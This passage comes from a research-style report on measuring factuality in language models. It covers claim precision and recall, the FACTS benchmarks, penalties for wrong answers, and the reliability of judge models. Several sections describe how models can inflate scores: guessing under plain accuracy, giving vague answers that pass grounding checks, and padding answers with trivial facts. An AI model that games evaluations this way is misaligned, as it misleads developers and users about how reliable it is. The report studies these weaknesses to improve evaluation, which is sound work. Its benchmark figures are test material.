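| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1 | 10.9 | 28.6 | 44.4 | 24.5 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3 | 9.1 | 38.6 | 42.6 | 33.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0 | 9.9 | 34.4 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 8.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9 | 4.8 | 35.5 | 37.9 | 20.7 | 6.2 |

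For every model on every set of prompts, the largest group of claims was those that the retrieved documents neither supported nor contradicted, so a precision of 14% doesn't mean that 86% of the claims were false. The documents also provided limited evidence, yielding an average of 11.4 facts per biography, while GPT-4o mini made about 28 claims per biography.

The recall figures are probably too low as well. The instructions for extracting facts are to find something new or unusual about the topic and avoid general statements, so the resulting list may favour curiosities over the basic facts a sensible short biography would include.

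Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. This is true on LongForm, but the gap is small for biographies, and three of the six models had higher recall than precision on LongFact. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest recall and the lowest precision on LongFact, partly because it wrote more, making about eight claims for every reference fact. GPT-4o mini got nearly the same recall with about five claims per reference fact, so length alone doesn't determine how much an answer covers.

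The models did better when the list contained only the most important fact, or the five most important, than when it contained all of them. This makes their low recall less discouraging, since a reader may not miss the less important facts.

### When the missing fact is the answer

An average can also hide the loss of the one fact the user wanted. Wanner and colleagues tested this with 6,733 questions. They had GPT-4o write a paragraph in answer to each question and then make two altered versions, one without the most important information and one with that information wrong.

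One question is which tribe Geronimo belonged to. The original answer correctly identifies him as Apache. One altered version omits the sentence about his tribe but keeps the rest, including remarks on his leadership and his resistance to military campaigns. The other changes "Apache" to "Sioux" in the opening sentence. Both altered versions are useless as answers, but most of their remaining claims are true.

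Besides the usual scores, Wanner and colleagues calculated precision and recall for vital information only. A language model labeled each claim in the answer as vital, okay or less important, without considering whether it was true, and AutoNuggetizer supplied the nuggets. They also used a stricter test that flags an answer if even one vital claim lacks support, or if even one vital nugget is missing. These are the results for questions with a single answer, in percent:

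| Measure | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, all claims | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Precision, vital claims | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Recall, all nuggets | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Recall, vital nuggets | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Flagged for an unsupported vital claim | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
| Flagged for a missing vital nugget | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 |

Removing the key fact had no real effect on precision, because precision depends only on the claims that remain. Making the key fact wrong lowered ordinary precision by only six points, since it was just one of about 22 claims. Precision for vital claims fell by 24 points, which is much closer to how a reader would judge the error.

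The tests that flag whole answers are of limited use because they also flag many of the originals. The test for unsupported claims caught about 90% of the answers with a wrong key fact, but it also flagged 45% of the originals. Some of the originals doubtless contained real errors, but probably far fewer than half did. The test for missing nuggets flagged 68% of the answers with a missing key fact and 54% of the originals, so a flag is weak evidence that something important is missing.

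It did worse on open-ended questions, flagging 91% of the answers that were missing a key fact and 87% of the originals. Those questions averaged nearly ten vital nuggets, and a one-paragraph answer will usually leave out at least one. For a biography, it isn't clear which fact is the key one.

The alterations were also larger than intended. Answers with a missing key fact averaged 16.9 claims, down from 22.4 in the originals, so part of the fall in recall comes from losing other facts. Even so, a developer would learn more from separate scores for vital and minor facts than from one average.

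### Lists that allow for choice and order

Besides leaving out importance, a plain list can't show that a good answer may need only some of its items. If someone asks which dishes use a certain ingredient, there may be dozens of good replies, and a list that requires every dish would fail almost all of them. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) presents a marking scheme that can express this, and a test called GAMUT built with it.

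The scheme describes what a good answer contains, including single facts, sets that must be complete, sets where a few examples are enough, steps in a fixed order, and relationships between things. It marks each part as critical, valuable or useful context. Fixed rules then turn the scheme into a list of simple checks, because judge models are more consistent when they answer narrow questions.

For example, if the scheme has a critical set of seven suitable dishes, the rules might produce one critical check that the answer names at least two of them. They also produce a less important check for each dish, so naming more earns extra credit. Naming a dish outside the set doesn't affect the score. For a process, there is a check for each step and another for the order, which should catch the kind of reordered events that FActScore missed.

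The judge decides whether the answer meets each check, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. If $M$, $P$, $S$ and $C$ are the numbers of each, the score at one level of importance is

$$s = \frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + S + 2C}$$

An answer that meets two checks, partly meets one and misses one scores 2.5/4, or 0.63. If it contradicts the last check instead of missing it, the score falls to 0.5/5, or 0.1. When a model is uncertain about a fact, leaving it out will therefore often give a higher score. The overall score gives 60% of the weight to critical checks, 30% to valuable ones and 10% to context.

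GAMUT has 1,813 questions about photographs, many of them taken with smart glasses, and an average of 15 checks per question. There is also a version that names the subject in words, so the model doesn't have to recognise it. These are the results for five of the 14 models. The middle columns give the percentage of checks that each model missed or contradicted in the photograph version:

| Model | Score with photographs | Missed | Contradicted | Score with text only |
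|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 29.2 | 4.1 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 38.6 | 2.6 | 59.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 4.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 54.3 | 3.4 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1 | 68.3 | 8.3 | 17.7 |

Omissions were far more common than errors for every model. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted the fewest checks of all 14 models but scored below Gemini 3.1 Pro because it missed more, so counting only errors would reverse their order. GPT-4o also contradicted fewer checks than GPT-5.4 but scored lower because it missed many more.

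Some of these omissions happen because the model doesn't recognise the object in the photograph. Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher when the question named the object. Even then, the best score was 73.7, so the strongest model still left out a good deal that the checks required.

The ranking doesn't seem to depend on the judge. Chen and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade the answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 produced an identical ranking, with scores within two points for every model. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and the marking schemes. Human annotators revised them and checked the evidence, but the marking schemes may still favour facts that Gemini tends to mention. Changing the judge can't reveal this bias, because every judge uses the same marking schemes. A fairer comparison would use marking schemes drafted by several different models.

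## Combining the tests into one verdict

An evaluator who has measured the precision and recall of two answers may still not know which is better, because one may have higher precision and the other higher recall. Evaluators commonly decide in one of four ways: they require an answer to pass every test, average the scores, take their harmonic mean, or report them side by side and let the reader choose. Different rules can rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

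### Two answers to a swimmer

Suppose someone who plans to swim at noon on Sunday asks what they need to know. Eight facts matter, and two of them are vital: swimmers must book, and the pool shuts from noon to one. The other six are minor, such as where to park and which coin the lockers take. The evaluator, perhaps with a judge model's help, gives each vital fact a weight of 1 and each minor fact 0.2.

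Answer A is "You have to book, and the pool shuts from noon to one." The evidence supports both claims. It also supports ten of the twelve claims in Answer B, which covers the booking rule and all six minor facts but leaves out the midday closure.

The harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, usually called F1, is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With the weights, the eight facts are worth 3.2 in total. A covers 2 of that and B covers 2.2, which gives these results:

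| Measure | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Recall, all facts equal | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Recall, weighted | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Average, all facts equal | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Average, weighted | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| F1, all facts equal | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| F1, weighted | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| No unsupported claims | Pass | Fail |

When every fact counts equally, B wins easily because six of the eight facts are minor and it covers them all. With the weights, A wins narrowly, but B would have the higher F1 if each minor fact had a weight of 0.22 instead of 0.2. Nobody can justify choosing 0.2 over 0.22, so an evaluator should treat the scores of 0.77 and 0.75 as a tie.

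The swimmer would still much prefer A, since with B they could turn up at a closed pool. Weighted recall doesn't reflect this well because six minor facts together outweigh one vital fact. If every answer had to include all the vital facts, A would pass and B would fail, whatever the other weights were.

A simple average lets a high score on one test make up for a low score on another. If an answer consists of one true claim that isn't on the list, such as the year the pool was built, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0. The simple average is 0.5, which is too generous, while F1 is 0. An answer has to do reasonably well on both measures to get a high F1.

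A ban on unsupported claims rewards short and cautious answers. It fails B however small its two errors are, and would also fail an answer with twelve invented claims. Reporting the scores side by side avoids these distortions, but it doesn't produce a ranking, and a developer can advertise whichever score looks best.

### One unsupported claim fails the answer

Google's FACTS suite uses all four rules in different places. Its four tests cover answers from a supplied document (Grounding), answers about images (Multimodal), answers from memory (Parametric) and answers found with a search engine (Search). Google DeepMind (2025) released 3,513 of the questions. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, runs the tests and keeps the remaining questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the answers.

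FACTS Grounding has the strictest rule, since a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented the original version, which has 1,719 human-written requests about documents in areas such as finance, medicine and law. Each request comes with an instruction to use only the document, and judge models then decide whether the document supports every claim that needs support.

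To stop models from passing with almost empty answers, the judges also decide whether each answer deals with the request, and an answer that doesn't is "ineligible" and counts as inaccurate. Jacovi and colleagues give three examples of answers that are faithful to their documents but ineligible:

- A user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy in a report that contains statistics and case studies. The answer is that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges.
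- A user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue."
- A user asks what an article gives as the main causes of the Great Depression. The answer is that it was a difficult time with many causes and effects.

All three would get perfect or near-perfect precision scores. A recall score would catch them, but asking a judge whether the answer addresses the request takes much less work than listing the important facts in every document.

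The original version disqualified an answer only if all three judges found it ineligible, so the check removed only the worst cases. Jacovi and colleagues report that this lowered scores by 1% to 5%. Averaged over the judges, the drop ranged from 0.4 points for OpenAI's o1-preview to 2.9 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. This moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash.

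The models with the highest grounding scores mostly lost more from the check than those with the lowest. This is partly because disqualifying an answer that has already failed doesn't lower the score. But before the check, o1-preview passed about 62% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Flash about 86%, and that difference is too small to explain a sevenfold gap in the losses. Some of the leading models' apparent faithfulness probably came from vague answers.

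The check also allows a milder kind of evasion, because an answer that meets its minimum gains nothing by including more. A model that could make ten useful claims will do better on this test by making only the three it is surest of, provided the judges accept those as a response.

Some evaluators make the rule less strict by adding a label. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) tested 17 models on 827 questions in Arabic. People marked whether each answer was a hallucination and, among the answers that weren't, separately marked "partial" hallucinations, which answer the main question correctly but add invented facts. FACTS Grounding has no such label, so it gives these answers the same verdict as ones that are wrong throughout.

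### Coverage and contradiction

FACTS Multimodal also requires an answer to pass two checks, but defines them differently. For each question about an image, people wrote a list of facts and marked some as essential. The coverage check tests whether the answer includes the essential facts. The contradiction check tests whether anything in the answer conflicts with the list, the image or common knowledge. An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both.

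One question is what a locomotive is and when it was introduced. The language model correctly identifies it as number 2203 of a Mexican railway, but dates the locomotive's model line to 1939 and the engine itself to 1945, while the date on the list is 1949. The answer covers one of the two essential facts and contradicts the other.

Another prompt asks for a description of a mural by Kay Rosen that shows the first nine letters of the alphabet, with the last two in yellow to spell "HI". The model includes all four essential facts, but it also describes the artist's signature as white text on the mural, when her name is in black below it. The signature isn't an essential fact, but the answer still fails because of the contradiction. Most readers would consider this a good description with a trivial mistake.

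The rule is more lenient than FACTS Grounding's in one respect, because an unsupported claim can pass as long as nothing contradicts it. The coverage check may be lenient too. When the researchers compared the judge with human raters, they counted an answer as covering the essential facts if the share it included passed a cut-off of 0.5. If the leaderboard uses the same cut-off, an answer can omit some essential facts and still pass. Answer B, which has one of its two vital facts, would be exactly at the cut-off.

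*The FACTS Leaderboard* reports the two checks separately as well as together, and the separate figures are more useful. These are the results for four models, in percent:

| Model | No contradiction | Essential facts covered | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8 | 67.7 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 64.7 | 59.9 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.0 | 58.3 | 41.8 |
| Grok 4 | 32.0 | 57.8 | 25.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first because it covers more, although it contradicts the evidence more often than GPT-5. GPT-5 is the better choice for someone who cares mainly about avoiding errors. Grok 4 covers the essential facts about as often as GPT-5.1, so its low overall score comes almost entirely from contradictions, but its developers couldn't tell that from the final column.

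### Averaging four different abilities

The FACTS Score is the plain average of a model's accuracy on the four tests. The table gives the December 2025 results for six of the 15 models, rounded to whole percentages. The last column is the harmonic mean of the same four scores and isn't part of the leaderboard.

| Model | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search | FACTS Score | Harmonic mean |
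|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69 | 46 | 76 | 84 | 69 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | 70 | 44 | 56 | 78 | 62 | 59 |
| o3 | 36 | 40 | 57 | 75 | 52 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62 | 39 | 31 | 73 | 51 | 45 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58 | 42 | 16 | 68 | 46 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 | 29 | 20 | 66 | 43 | 34 |

OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same average, the FACTS Score, but the choice between them matters because their strengths are nearly opposite. Claude kept to the documents it was given in 62% of answers, compared with 36% for o3. From memory, o3 answered 57% of the questions correctly, compared with 31% for Claude. Claude is the better choice for a law firm that wants summaries of contracts, and o3 is the better choice for someone writing a quiz without internet access.

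GPT-5 mini is even more uneven, at 58% on Grounding and 16% on Parametric. The harmonic mean of its scores is 12 points below their average, which puts it a fraction below Claude Sonnet 4, even though Claude Sonnet 4's average is three points lower than GPT-5 mini's. That penalty would be right for a general assistant that has to do all four jobs, but wrong for a tool that always has a document or a search engine available, because GPT-5 mini's poor memory would hardly matter there.

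The model with the highest overall score isn't the best choice for every job. Gemini 3 Pro leads because of its memory and use of search, but the older Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it on Grounding by 74% to 69%. The researchers recommend looking at the four tests separately and publish a leaderboard for each.

Newer models have replaced most of those in the table, so it is better evidence about scoring rules than about which model to use now. In November 2026, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) reported benchmark results in which Gemini 4 Carbon was the least likely model to hallucinate. A buyer should ask how any such ranking treats questions that a model declines to answer.

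### Right more often, or wrong less often

FACTS Parametric shows how much the treatment of abstentions can matter. Its 2,104 questions are about single facts that people search for, such as the boiling point of a chemical or who played the harmonica on a television theme. It includes only questions that five openly available models all failed to answer.

o3 had higher accuracy than GPT-5, answering 57.0% of all questions correctly against 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 answered 64.3% correctly and o3 58.2%. GPT-5 also had the higher F1, at 59.7 against 57.6.

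By subtraction, o3 gave wrong answers to about 41% of the questions and GPT-5 to about 31%, though both figures include a few answers that the judge couldn't settle. Per hundred questions, o3 therefore gave about ten more wrong answers than GPT-5 and about one more right answer. GPT-5 is the better choice if a wrong answer does at least an eighth as much harm as a right answer does good.

FACTS Search has a similar case. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 88.2% of the questions it attempted, compared with 80.7% for o3, but o3 had higher overall accuracy because it declined fewer questions.

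Accuracy on attempted questions isn't a safe replacement, because a model can raise it by declining more questions. F1 limits this but still rewards some bad guesses, as on SimpleQA.

The FACTS Score uses plain accuracy, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. If GPT-5 had guessed at every Parametric question it declined and got one in ten right, it would have matched o3. Its FACTS Score would have risen by about 0.3 points, just enough to move it past Gemini 2.5 Pro into second place. It would also have given about 12 more wrong answers per hundred questions. The disqualification rule in FACTS Grounding has the same weakness, since an evasive answer and an invented one both score zero. This matters less in Grounding because the document should always contain what the user asked for, so a model seldom has a good reason to decline.

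### The case for penalising errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of scoring is a large part of why models still make things up. It compares models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for either a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can raise their score but can't lower it.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to reply only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

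The first of the argument's two parts concerns pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that fits this text well will still produce some errors, even if the text contains none. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let a model work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

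Kalai and colleagues argue that later training doesn't remove these errors because developers tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, most of which give no credit for declining to answer. Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined grade answers strictly as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, uses a judge model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. A model that always answers "I don't know" when uncertain will therefore score lower on most leaderboards than an otherwise identical model that guesses.

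For this reason they don't think another hallucination test will help much. They want the main benchmarks to change, including ones like SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix faults in software. Each question would come with a confidence target $t$. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. If a model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering then pays only if

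$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 points (the preprint misprints this as 2), and 0.9 means 9 points.

Applying these penalties to the FACTS Parametric results gives the following scores per hundred questions:

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
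| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 1.4 | 22.2 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 9.8 |
| o3 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 41.1 | 57.0 | 15.9 | −66.3 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 24.7 | −37.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 16.4 | 16.0 | −0.4 | −33.2 |

GPT-5 mini's accuracy is only 16%, mostly because it often declined to answer. It overtakes both GPT-5 and o3 when each wrong answer subtracts three points. Of the 15 models, only Gemini 3 Pro scores above zero at that penalty, so every other model would have done better by declining every question.

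This is not a fair test of the models, because their prompts didn't mention the penalties. Kalai and colleagues insist on stating the target in the question for this reason. If a benchmark doesn't disclose its penalty, developers have to guess how cautious their models should be, and they can reasonably object to the penalty chosen. With a stated target, one model could in principle do best at every target by answering more questions when it is low and fewer when it is high.

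The scheme suits questions with one short answer. For a biography, Kalai and colleagues suggest counting any response with at least one falsehood as an error. FACTS Grounding uses the same rule, which favours responses that say little. Kalai and colleagues accept that it would be more natural to consider the number of errors. One way to extend the scheme to longer answers is to mark them as Chen and colleagues do, counting a contradiction twice as heavily as an omission.

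### Is the problem really the scoring?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the diagnosis and blame the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They argue that a transformer only continues patterns in text and has no internal record of what it does and doesn't know. In their view, it can't withhold an answer, so no scoring rule can teach it when to do so. They propose a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks claims against a structured store of facts and makes the system decline to answer when a claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their experiments.

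Some of this is hard to reconcile with how models behave. GPT-5 mini declined two-thirds of the FACTS Parametric questions without any such program. Models also seem to decline selectively. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Over 1,000 questions, the model was more likely to decline when this confidence was low, and confidence had about ten times as much effect as other predictors, such as question difficulty. A scoring rule can work as long as there is a signal that training can strengthen, so it doesn't depend on the philosophical question of whether the model "knows what it knows."

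The two sides are also closer than the rebuttal suggests. Kalai and colleagues agree that errors start in pretraining, and their proof doesn't depend on transformers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that no model will reach 100% accuracy, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. But it also says that hallucination isn't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer those questions. The Licensing Oracle shows that an outside check can work where someone has already recorded the facts, but not that it is the only method that can work.

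A better objection is that nobody has shown how much of the problem scoring causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate their effects in an experiment. If most false answers come from models that can't tell they are wrong, new scoring rules will achieve less than the exam analogy suggests.

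### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Several researchers have tested the practical proposal by telling models the scoring rule, and the results are mostly discouraging. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also varied the penalty in the prompt. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), the penalties only partly changed how often models declined to answer in the earlier study, and hardly changed it in the later one.

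Rewarding "I don't know" seems to work better than punishing errors. *I-CALM* (2026) offered models 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so a model should answer only if it is more than 70% sure. According to Moon, models responded far more to the reward for declining than to the size of the penalty, whereas a model calculating its expected score would respond to both.

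Moon's own experiments suggest that models' behavior often depends on the wording of the rule and not on the number in it. He tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions, using a rule equivalent to Kalai and colleagues'. At a target of 0.75, the models declined to answer 20% of the questions on average. Adding one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models decline more often, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

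The models almost entirely ignored the target even when they didn't have to judge their own chances of being correct. Moon gave them a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the target, they averaged 0.037.

These models have at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones do somewhat better. Moon describes a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models declined to answer more often as the target rose. But at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that always declines.

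None of this refutes the argument about incentives. Developers trained these models under the old scoring, so one sentence in a prompt was unlikely to undo the effect. Training models with penalties is a better test, and the evidence from it is mixed. Moon reports that in *Honesty over Accuracy*, models trained for one fixed penalty did well when the penalty was high, but a single model trained to adjust to different penalties responded only weakly. This weak response weakens the case that one model can do best at every target.

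A developer could instead leave the decision to a separate program, which estimates how likely the model's answer is to be right and withholds it if the estimate is below the target. Raising the target can then never make the system answer more questions. This method works only if the estimates are good, and Moon found that they didn't transfer well. When he tuned them on one set of questions and used them on another, the program did worse at a target of 0.75 than adding the "I abstain" line did.

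Moon recommends that anyone who uses a stated scoring rule publish how often the model declined, whether that rate changed with the target, and which questions the model answered. His small models declined 91% of the time, which would look like admirable caution if only the first figure were published.

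## How far automated judges can be trusted

Judge models produce most of the published scores for the four tests, but they can make mistakes. To find out how often they do, evaluators have people label a sample of answers, run the judge on the same sample and compare the labels.

Accuracy, the share of answers on which the judge agrees with human raters, is misleading when most answers are good. If 87 out of 100 answers are good, a judge that passes everything is 87% accurate but catches none of the 13 bad answers.

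Macro-F1 exposes such a judge. For bad answers, precision is the share of the judge's fails that really are bad, and recall is the share of bad answers that it fails. F1 on bad answers is the harmonic mean of the two. The evaluator works out F1 on good answers in the same way and takes the average:

$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{F_1(\text{good}) + F_1(\text{bad})}{2}$$

The judge that passes everything gets 0.93 on good answers and 0 on bad ones, so its macro-F1 is about 0.47.

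Jacovi and colleagues found almost exactly this judge when they tried seven prompts on each of three models. With one prompt, GPT-4o was 83.7% accurate but passed 61 of the 62 bad answers, for a macro-F1 of 47 out of 100. With the prompt they chose instead, it was less accurate, at 80.5%, but passed only 20 of the bad answers, for a macro-F1 of 69.7.

Cohen's kappa is another common correction. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce, given how often the judge and the people use each label:

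$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge matched the researchers on 43 of 45 labels, but kappa was only 0.65. Nearly all the labels were the same, so chance alone would have given about 87% agreement. But a low kappa on such a sample doesn't prove that the judge is bad, since it depends on only two mistakes.

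### The FACTS judges

These are the results for the judges that Google chose for the two versions of FACTS Grounding. The counts follow from the published error rates:

| Judge | Version | Macro-F1 | F1 on bad answers | Bad answers passed | Good answers failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | First | 71.5 | 50.5 | 35 of 62 | 18 of 344 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First | 70.2 | 50.4 | 28 of 62 | 39 of 344 |
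| GPT-4o | First | 69.7 | 51.5 | 20 of 62 | 59 of 344 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Second | 65.3 | 46.2 | 35 of 68 | 42 of 252 |
| GPT-5 | Second | 65.2 | 50.3 | 22 of 68 | 69 of 252 |

(Jacovi and colleagues give the size of the first set as 402 answers, 13% of them bad, but their error rates fit 406 answers, 15% of them bad.)

These are weak judges. GPT-5 failed 115 answers in the second set, but people considered only 46 of those bad. A judge that passed every answer would have been 79% accurate, compared with 72% for GPT-5 and 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first-version figures probably also make the judges look slightly better than they are, because Jacovi and colleagues picked the best of seven prompts using the same answers they report results for.

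The second set contains different answers and seems to be harder, so the fall from about 70 to 65 doesn't mean that the newer judges are worse. *The FACTS Leaderboard* ran the three old judges on the second set with the first version's prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 56.9, GPT-4o 59.7 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 53.2, all at least ten points below their earlier results.

The judges for questions about images did somewhat better. The coverage judge estimated how many essential facts an answer included, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.64 with people's. When the researchers converted these estimates to pass or fail, the judge had a macro-F1 of 72.3 and failed 36% of the answers that people would have passed. The contradiction judge had a macro-F1 of 78.2. It found 78% of the contradictions, but more than a third of those it reported were not real.

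The weakest FACTS judges are those that decide whether an answer deals with the user's request. In the first version, their macro-F1 was between 55 and 61. The error rates imply that 150 of the 450 test answers were in the class the judges had to detect, presumably the ineligible ones, and that each judge found between 29 and 56 of them. Since all three judges had to agree to disqualify an answer, many evasive answers must have got through.

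### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Automated checkers used to be poor at finding false claims. In a 2023 study cited in Wang and colleagues' survey of factuality, the best checker, GPT-4 with evidence from Google, detected false claims with an F1 of 0.63. With evidence from PerplexityAI, F1 was 0.53.

Newer judges do well when they have a reference answer. In *ListQA* (2026), where the answers are lists of facts, the judge agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 list items, with a kappa of 0.79. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, the judge was 92.7% accurate on 300 answers.

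Some judges also come close to people at checking claims against a document. *DocScope* (2026), a test of how well models understand long documents, tried GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of factual consistency and got a macro-F1 of 0.88 to 0.90. In *FACTUM* (2026), a study of false citations, the judge agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.71).

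Those results don't carry over to every subject. *Peerify* (2026) asked models to check claims from peer reviews of scientific papers, where each claim has one of four labels. On 300 claims labeled by hand, no model scored above 0.38 out of 1.

Reliability also varies between criteria, even for the same judge and the same answers. Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Healthier LLMs*, had two experts and a judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, assess 100 answers about British public health guidance. These are the kappas:

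| Criterion | Expert and expert | Judge and first expert | Judge and second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Completeness | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Factual consistency | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The judge was as good as a second expert at assessing faithfulness, but close to useless at assessing factual consistency. Factual consistency here means that the parts of the answer that relate to the guidance reflect it accurately, so it is closer to faithfulness than to factuality. The judges in *DocScope* did well on a criterion with the same name, so judges that do well on "factual consistency" in one evaluation may not do well in another.

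A single score can also hide whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight judges on 624 claims with citations, many of which the researchers had altered to be wrong. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had nearly the same F1 (0.67 and 0.65) for judging whether the source supported the claim. But GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47% of the supported claims, while GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% and passed more claims overall than it should have. Training a model with the stricter judge might teach it to avoid citing anything.

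More expensive judges were not reliably better. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, yet GPT-5-mini, one of the cheaper judges, was best at deciding whether a source was relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest for factual support, though its lead was within the margin of error. I'd treat both results with some caution because these were the only two judges that had helped produce the reference labels. People reviewed those labels but may not have removed every mistake the labels shared with the judges.

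### Splitting and padding

Precision depends on how finely a program splits an answer, and the effect can be much larger than in the Marie Curie example. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, use the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. If a program splits the sentence into "he was a French mathematician" and "he was a philosopher and food critic", both claims are false and precision is 0%. If it splits the sentence into four claims, that he was French, a mathematician, a philosopher and a food critic, two are true and precision is 50%.

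Wanner and colleagues used six methods to split the same biographies into claims. Depending on the method, the average number of claims that were actually in the text ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 per biography. The FActScore also changed with the method, and the method that split most finely gave a lower score than most of the others.

Splitting text into claims can also add errors. About 14% of the claims from one method, which relied on grammatical analysis, weren't supported by the original sentence. For example, the method turned a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". An evaluator who counts such a claim as false penalizes the model for the splitting method's mistake. Wanner and colleagues recommend first checking each claim against the sentence it came from and discarding any that the sentence doesn't support.

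Rewriting claims so that they stand alone also changes the verdicts. In *DnDScore* (2024), it changed the verdict on 19% of claims, mostly from false to true. VeriFact's repairs mostly changed verdicts from true to false, probably because they restored missing conditions, whereas replacing "she" with a name only makes it easier to find evidence for a true claim.

Padding an answer with trivial facts can raise its precision through the same arithmetic. The answer about Marie Curie had four supported claims out of five, or 80%. If the model added that Warsaw is a city, that physics is a science and three more facts of that kind, precision would rise to 9/10, or 90%, although the claim about the prize in medicine would still be wrong. A more accurate judge wouldn't help, because all five additions are true. The evaluator would have to discard trivial claims or give them less weight.

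### Judges that grade their own answers

Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. The table gives the percentage of answers that each judge passed on the public half of the first FACTS Grounding test, before the check for evasive answers:

| Answers from | Judge: Gemini 1.5 Pro | Judge: GPT-4o | Judge: Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
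| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 91.4 | 82.0 | 84.9 |
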